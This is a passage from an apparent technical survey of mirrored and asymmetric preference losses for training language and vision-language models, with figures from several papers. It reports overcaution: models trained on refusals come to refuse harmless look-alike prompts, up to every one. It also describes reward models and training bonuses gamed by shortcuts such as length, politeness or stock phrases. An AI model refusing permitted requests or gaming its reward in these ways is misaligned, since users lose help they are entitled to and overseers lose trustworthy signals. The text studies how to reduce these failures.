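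The paper's remedy adds a training stage before the model learns any refusals. This stage uses a contrastive loss to push the model's internal representations of 500 harmful prompts away from those of 250 harmless look-alikes. The loss compares prompts without responses, so it is not a mirrored preference loss. The paper reports that the method reduces needless refusals while preserving safety. The 250 look-alikes came from XSTest, which the paper also uses as a test, so results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the method works on new prompts.

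A more direct approach is to pair each harmful training prompt with a harmless version. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training prompts and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts at first, and 100% after training on refusals alone.

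General instruction data did not solve the problem. In the next experiment, the researchers trained the same model on harmful prompts with refusals, plus either about 22,000 general instruction examples from the Alpaca dataset or 248 twins of the harmful prompts, paired with answers.

| Benign training data | Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | Maths problems refused (GSM8K) | Look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) |
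|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 5.00% | 0% | 16.83% | 85.71% |
| About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57.22% | 95.75% | 99.85% | 1.36% |
| 248 harmless twins | 21.11% | 0.99% | 59.21% | 7.95% |

The twins worked much better with about a hundredth of the data, though the model still refused more than half of the OR-Bench look-alikes. They also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. This effect was larger with a reinforcement-learning method, where replacing Alpaca with twins raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests not refused from 8.22% to 25.33%. The refusal rates are approximate because they are based on a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

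Xue and colleagues also varied how closely the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones by replacing the twins with rewrites that dropped one or more details of the original. The refusal rate on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56% for the closer rewrites and 60.34% for the looser ones. The share of SORRY-Bench requests not refused fell from 7.95% to 3.46% and 4.23%, respectively. The benefit therefore depends on how closely the paired prompts match, as well as on including prompts that are answered.

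López-Ávila and colleagues came closest to adding only the mirrored half. They rewrote harmful political prompts as harmless ones on the same subject, and compared training with and without 4,986 of these harmless prompts. They then tested on 1,539 new harmful prompts and 1,539 new harmless ones.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless counterparts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
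| Without harmless counterparts | 91.88% | 32.94% | 58.94 points |
| With harmless counterparts | 87.72% | 4.16% | 83.56 points |

The model refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and about 64 fewer harmful ones. If it had only become less willing to refuse, its refusal rates for both kinds of prompt would probably have fallen by more similar amounts. The difference suggests that it learned to tell them apart.

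Even in this comparison, adding the mirror also adds data. A stricter control would add the same number of harmless prompts on unrelated subjects. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that such prompts would help less, but they used different models and a different kind of harmful request.

Both groups trained only on the right response for each prompt, so neither used a contrastive preference loss. López-Ávila and colleagues trained on refusals for harmful prompts and kept the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original model's. When refusing and answering are the main options, raising the probability of one lowers the other, so supervised training on both harmful and harmless prompts should act much like a pair of mirrored response-side comparisons. The experiments do not show whether a preference loss would work better.

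### Following a supplied document

Developers often train a model to answer from a document it is given. This can fail if every training document agrees with what the model has already learned. Suppose a document gives a bridge's opening year as 1932, the model has already learned that year, and the rejected answer is 1934. The model can lower the loss by favouring 1932 without using the document.

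The mirrored comparison needs a second document that gives the date as 1934. The question stays the same, but 1934 is now the correct answer, so a fixed preference for either date no longer helps.

As in the flower example, a strong preference the model had before training can remain even after the mirrored loss falls. The model may still answer 1932 whichever document it is given, so developers should also measure paired accuracy.

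The sentence pairs of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, described earlier, had a similar design, with the rewritten premise corresponding to the document. However, they trained their models on labelled examples rather than preference pairs, so their result supports using balanced data but doesn't isolate the effect of a mirrored preference loss.

If mirrored pairs that change the document always reward the answer that matches it, the model learns to follow the supplied text even when it is wrong. Always rewarding the answer from the model's memory would teach it to discount documents. If developers want the model to judge a document's reliability, the input has to contain evidence of that reliability. For example, training could favor the document's answer when the document comes from the bridge's official records, and the answer from memory when the document is an anonymous post with known errors.

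### Reward models that overlook the prompt

The separate reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback is usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. If the preferred responses tend to be longer or more polite, the reward model can learn to score responses on those qualities, largely regardless of the prompt. The language model would then learn to give long or polite responses to every prompt.

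An input-only bias matters less in a text-only reward model, because it doesn't change which response to a prompt scores highest. The main risk is a response-only bias, and mirrored rows protect against it.

A developer can measure this bias with two similar prompts and a suitable response to each. The four scores give the match gap d as before, and the bias is

u = [ (A − B) − (D − C) ] / 2

Suppose the scores for A, B, C and D are 5, 3, 4.5 and 4. Then d is 0.75 but u is 1.25, so the reward model scores the first response higher under both prompts. An ordinary test on the first prompt alone would count this as a success. The instruction pairs built for IOPO and RPO could be used both to test reward models under paired prompts and to train them.

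The safety data for Nvidia's language model Nemotron 3 Nano is partly mirrored. It ranks safe responses above unsafe ones on harmful prompts and helpful answers above refusals on safe prompts, so refusals can win on some prompts and lose on others. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) presents this design as suitable for training reward models that are safe and less prone to favour needless refusals.

This balances the roles across the dataset, but it doesn't mirror individual pairs. The recipe doesn't require each harmful prompt to have a harmless twin, or the same refusal to win in one comparison and lose in another. The losing refusals also come from special prompt templates. If they are worded differently from the winning refusals, a reward model could learn to penalize their wording whether or not the prompt is harmful. Using the same refusal for both prompts in a pair would remove that difference.

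A controlled experiment could train three reward models on equal numbers of comparisons. The first would use only harmful prompts, the second would use unrelated harmful and safe prompts, and the third would use harmful prompts and their harmless twins, with the same two responses for both prompts in a pair. Measuring d and u on new twins would show how much balanced roles help and how much close mirrored pairs add.

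## When is an asymmetric loss the better choice?

Mirrored comparisons stop a model from reducing its loss by favoring one response regardless of the input, but they don't ensure that the correct response stays probable. Some researchers therefore weight the chosen and rejected responses differently in the loss. Others keep a one-sided loss because it doesn't require a second correct response. Some preferences also have no valid mirror, because the losing response is bad for every input.

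### When both answers become less probable

Suppose a model gives "two flowers" and "one flower" a probability of 40% each, whichever photograph it sees. Training with a β of 0.1 then changes the probabilities in the same way for both photographs:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | All other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| After training | 20% | 1% | 79% |

In this example of likelihood displacement, the right answer has lost half its probability, but the wrong answer has lost far more. The DPO margin for each photograph therefore rises from zero to 0.1 × (log 0.5 − log 0.025), or 0.30, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55.

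Mirroring does not prevent it. All four margins in the flower table are now 0.30, and the mirrored response-side loss has fallen from 1.39 to 1.11. In the reward split, the match gap d is 0.30 and both biases are zero, as intended, but k, the average of the four rewards, has fallen from zero to −0.22. Every comparison subtracts one reward from another, so k cancels out of all of them.

The harm depends on where the lost probability goes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the example, a shift from "two flowers" to "a pair of flowers" would be benign, but a shift to "three flowers" would not. The paper found catastrophic cases even when a model trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that text models gave both chosen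 and rejected responses lower probability after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

S-VCO also compares rewards with and without an image, but its loss still depends only on the differences between rewards, so it doesn't fix their absolute values. For example, rewards of −1 with the matching image, −2 with no image and −3 with the contradictory image give the same loss as rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

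The anchors in mDPO and SymMPO act on a single reward, so they directly penalize a fall in that reward, but only mildly. In the example, halving the right answer's probability raises the anchor loss from 0.69 to 0.73 but lowers the DPO loss by 0.14, so their sum still falls.

Adding more anchors did not clearly help. When Wang and colleagues added one that holds the rejected response below its starting probability, Bunny's hallucination rate fell from 42% to 39% on MMHalBench but rose from 27.0% to 29.3% on Object HalBench. With a further anchor for the losing image, the rates were 40% on MMHalBench and 34.7% on Object HalBench.

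### Pushing the two responses with different strengths

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that displacement is especially harmful in vision-language models. Two descriptions of the same picture share many correct words, such as the names of objects in it. Training that makes the rejected description less likely can also make those words less likely in the chosen one. The model then relies more on common patterns in text than on the image. If this is right, it matters for mirrored training too, because datasets such as VTC deliberately give both responses nearly the same wording.

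Their loss multiplies the rejected reward by a changing coefficient α:

L = −log σ( r(m, x, y⁺) − α r(m, x, y⁻) )

α = [ r(m, x, y⁺) − τ ] / r(m, x, y⁻), limited to between 0 and 1

The target margin τ is 0.1 times the number of tokens in the two responses together. Training treats α as a constant when it computes the gradient. As long as the rejected reward is negative, α stays at 1 until the margin reaches the target, and the loss is ordinary DPO. After that α shrinks. Here are three cases for a pair of ten-token responses, where τ is 2:

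| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | −2 | 4.5 | 0 |

In the experiments, the researchers kept α between 0.3 and 0.95.

This eases the pressure on the rejected response, as the paper says, but only relative to the chosen one. In the middle row, an α of 0.5 lowers the value inside the sigmoid from 3 to 2, which gives the whole pair a larger weight. DPO would push both responses by about 0.05, while ACPO pushes the rejected response by 0.06 and the chosen one by 0.12. The main change is therefore a stronger upward push on the chosen response. Early in training, the rejected reward can still be slightly positive while the target is unmet. In that case α drops to its lower limit, which also favours raising the chosen response.

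An α below 1 also has a theoretical drawback. The partition function no longer cancels, which leaves the term (1 − α) β log Z(m, x). By the standard Liu and colleagues apply to image comparisons, ACPO does not follow from DPO's derivation either.

Huang and colleagues trained two sizes of InternVL3, a vision-language model, on about 320,000 private preference pairs. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and RealworldQA consists of questions about everyday photographs. DPO-Shift makes a fixed adjustment, while ACPO's adjustment varies.

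| Training | POPE, 14B model | POPE, 8B model | RealworldQA, 14B model | RealworldQA, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 88.80 | 69.0 | 71.2 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 | 70.0 | 71.4 |

On these tests, DPO made both models worse and ACPO left them slightly better than before training, so most of ACPO's lead over DPO comes from avoiding that decline. ACPO's gain was larger on MM-IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions about images. The 14B model scored 48% on MM-IFEval before training, 50% after DPO and 57% after ACPO.

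Fixing α at 1 turns ACPO back into DPO, so the rise in POPE from 86.89 to 89.22 is the effect of the whole method. Fixing α left MMBench, a general test, at 83.0%. Replacing the length-based target with a fixed one lowered MMBench to 80.8% and POPE to 88.51. Huang and colleagues report that ACPO's lead over DPO on the main hallucination benchmarks is statistically significant, but their bootstrap test doesn't cover variation between training runs.

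The evidence that displacement caused DPO's errors is weaker. By the end of training, the average reward of the chosen responses was about +2 with DPO and +10 with ACPO. DPO's figure had fallen from an earlier peak, but a positive reward means the chosen responses were still more probable than before training. By the definition in *Unintentional Unalignment*, there was no displacement on average, though the chosen responses in some pairs may have become less probable. ACPO scored better, but the experiment doesn't show that a collapse had to be prevented.

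The paper also doesn't show directly that DPO made the models abandon visual evidence. In a case study, the ACPO model's attention to the image was on average 4.66% higher than the DPO model's, but this doesn't establish that the answer depends on the image. Swapping the image and checking whether the answer changes would be a better test.

ACPO's loss is asymmetric in how hard it pushes each response. This does not affect which response can be preferred, and it does not remove a response-only bias. In the captioning data, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model's own starting version wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without the image, so a model could lower the loss by copying GPT-4o's style.

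The two ideas can therefore be combined. With the same α in both halves, a mirrored version would be

L = −log σ( A − αB ) − log σ( D − αC )

Substituting the reward split turns the two values inside the sigmoids into M + b and M − b, where

M = (1 − α) k + (1 + α) d / 2

b = (1 + α) u / 2 + (1 − α) v / 2

The convexity argument still applies, so for a given M the loss is lowest when b is zero, which happens when neither bias is present or when the two offset each other. The average reward k now appears in the loss, so a general fall in the probabilities raises the loss. ACPO would normally compute a different α for each half, which would make the cancellation only approximate.

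A short literature search found no method that combines mirrored comparisons with ACPO's weighting. SymMPO comes closest because it mirrors the response comparison and anchors both chosen responses.

### Comparing an answer with and without the image

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, present a method called VIGIL that needs neither a second image nor a second correct response. It compares the chosen response under normal conditions with the same response in a blind state. In the blind state the model receives the same image and text, but a mask in every layer of the language model prevents the text from drawing on the image. For "two flowers", the loss is

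L_blind = −log σ( A − N )

where N is the reward under the mask. This is S-VCO's attend term without the reject term or the mirrored half. The full method adds an ordinary DPO comparison with a rejected response that mentions plausible but absent details.

Since VIGIL uses no altered image, the model cannot learn to recognise editing marks. A different bias can lower the loss instead. As in the analysis of S-VCO,

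A − N = (d + v)/2 + w

where w is a preference for seeing any image over seeing none. If w is 4 and the other terms are zero, the loss is 0.018, the same as for a model with a match gap of 8. Such a model makes "two flowers" more probable whenever it can see a photograph, including the photograph of one flower. The DPO part of the loss also leaves the response-only bias u unopposed.

VIGIL gives each example its own weight in the blind comparison:

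weight = 1 − tanh | log π(y⁺ | image visible) − log π(y⁺ | image masked) |

The weighting is meant to reduce training on responses that already depend on the image. But because the formula takes an absolute value, the weight is also small when the image makes the right response less probable. For example, a log-probability of −42 with the image and −40 without it gives a weight of 0.04. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in their base model. As written, the formula gives almost no weight to the examples that most need correcting. Even so, removing the weighting lowered the score on POPE's random questions from 88.5 to 87.4.

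The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In RefCOCOg, a model must locate the object that a phrase describes. The last two rows show results on examples that depend heavily on the image.

| Measure | Before preference training | DPO | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, adversarial questions | 80.5 | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| RefCOCOg, objects located | 45.2 | 44.8 | 49.5 |
| Log-probability gained from seeing the image | 1.2 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
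| Uncertainty in the blind state (entropy) | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.88 |

Xiao and colleagues present the last two rows as proof that the model's answers now depend on the image. Both numbers would also rise if the model had learned only w, since the loss directly rewards a gap between seeing the image and not seeing it. The RefCOCOg result is better evidence, because a general preference for visible images can't help a model find a particular object. So the match term probably grew, but the paper reports no test with a swapped image, and it's unclear how much of the 7.2 comes from w.

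The benefit may also be smaller than one comparison in the paper suggests. That comparison gives VIGIL a 5.7-point lead over DPO on POPE's random questions, but it uses a DPO score of 82.8, which the main results list for the adversarial questions. In the main results, VIGIL's lead on the random questions is 2.3 points.

Adding S-VCO's reject term remedies the bias w with little extra data. The term requires a second image for which "two flowers" is wrong, but not a correct response to that image.

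The main argument for an asymmetric loss is that it can take less work to collect the data and train the model. VIGIL works with ordinary preference pairs, and training on a quarter of its 120,000 pairs gave about the same average score as DA-DPO on all of them (66.0 against 65.9). The model's scores on text-only tests of general knowledge and maths each changed by only 0.2 points.

### Rewarding sensitivity during reinforcement learning

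*CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model learns from its own answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a rule marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more probable.

CFPO adds a bonus for depending on the image. In each attention layer, it finds the image features that the question attends to most and replaces them with the average of all the image features. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under normal conditions divided by its probability after this replacement. The bonus is

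γ ( ρ − log ρ − 1 )

where γ is 0.01 or 0.02. The bonus is zero when ρ is 1 and positive on both sides of it. It is 0.31γ when the intact features double the answer's probability and 0.19γ when they halve it. A model could therefore earn the bonus with any habit that depends on the features being intact, such as a stock phrase, even if that habit had nothing to do with what the picture shows.

Only the reward for correct answers distinguishes useful from useless sensitivity. It also discourages a fixed answer, as long as the correct answers vary across the training questions. But as with a dataset that only balances its roles, a question's wording may still reveal its answer.

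Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 38,870 questions and averaged its accuracy over ten benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without the penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. PAPO is an earlier method that masks random parts of the image.

| Added method | With GRPO | With DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| PAPO | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| CFPO | 55.3% | 58.5% |

The gains are consistent but modest. On POPE, CFPO improved on DAPO by only 0.1 points. The best DAPO version also includes a term that keeps the model's answers varied. Without that term, the average was 57.4%, so the term may account for more than a third of the gain over plain DAPO.

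The bonus may sometimes reduce accuracy. With DAPO and no variety term, raising γ from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered average accuracy from 57.4% to 56.4%. Accuracy fell late in training as the model's answers became less varied. We would expect this if training raised the bonus at the expense of correct answers, but Yu and colleagues don't report which changes in the answers raised the bonus.

The choice of replacement features also mattered. CFPO did no better than GRPO alone when it used the average of the text features instead of the image features. VIGIL scored lowest when its blind state was a black image (84.7 on POPE's adversarial questions, against 86.9 with the mask). One explanation, which neither paper tests, is that a model easily recognises an unnatural input and learns to react to that instead of to the missing detail.

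### Preferences with no valid mirror

Some responses are bad under every input. Suppose the first response is "There are flowers in the picture" and the second repeats that sentence ten times. The first is better for both flower photographs, so the correct rewards have a large response-only part u and a match gap d of zero.

A mirrored comparison would have to declare the repeated sentence the winner for one of the photographs, which is false. It would also undo the lesson, because for any fixed d the symmetric loss is lowest when u is zero. The right second comparison has the same winner as the first:

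L = −log σ( u + d ) − log σ( u − d )

This is the symmetric loss with u and d exchanged, so for any fixed u it is lowest when d is zero. Training on the same winner under many inputs therefore pushes the model toward a preference that does not depend on the input, while mirrored training pushes it toward one that does.

To choose between a symmetric and an asymmetric loss, a developer can ask whether any realistic input would make the losing response the right one. For many preferences that look one-sided, such inputs exist. For example, a short answer is usually better than a long one, but not when the user asks for detail.

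One dataset can need both mirrored and one-sided comparisons. A refusal should win when the prompt asks for help making a nerve agent and lose when the prompt asks how nerve agents affect the body. Working instructions for making the agent should lose under both prompts.
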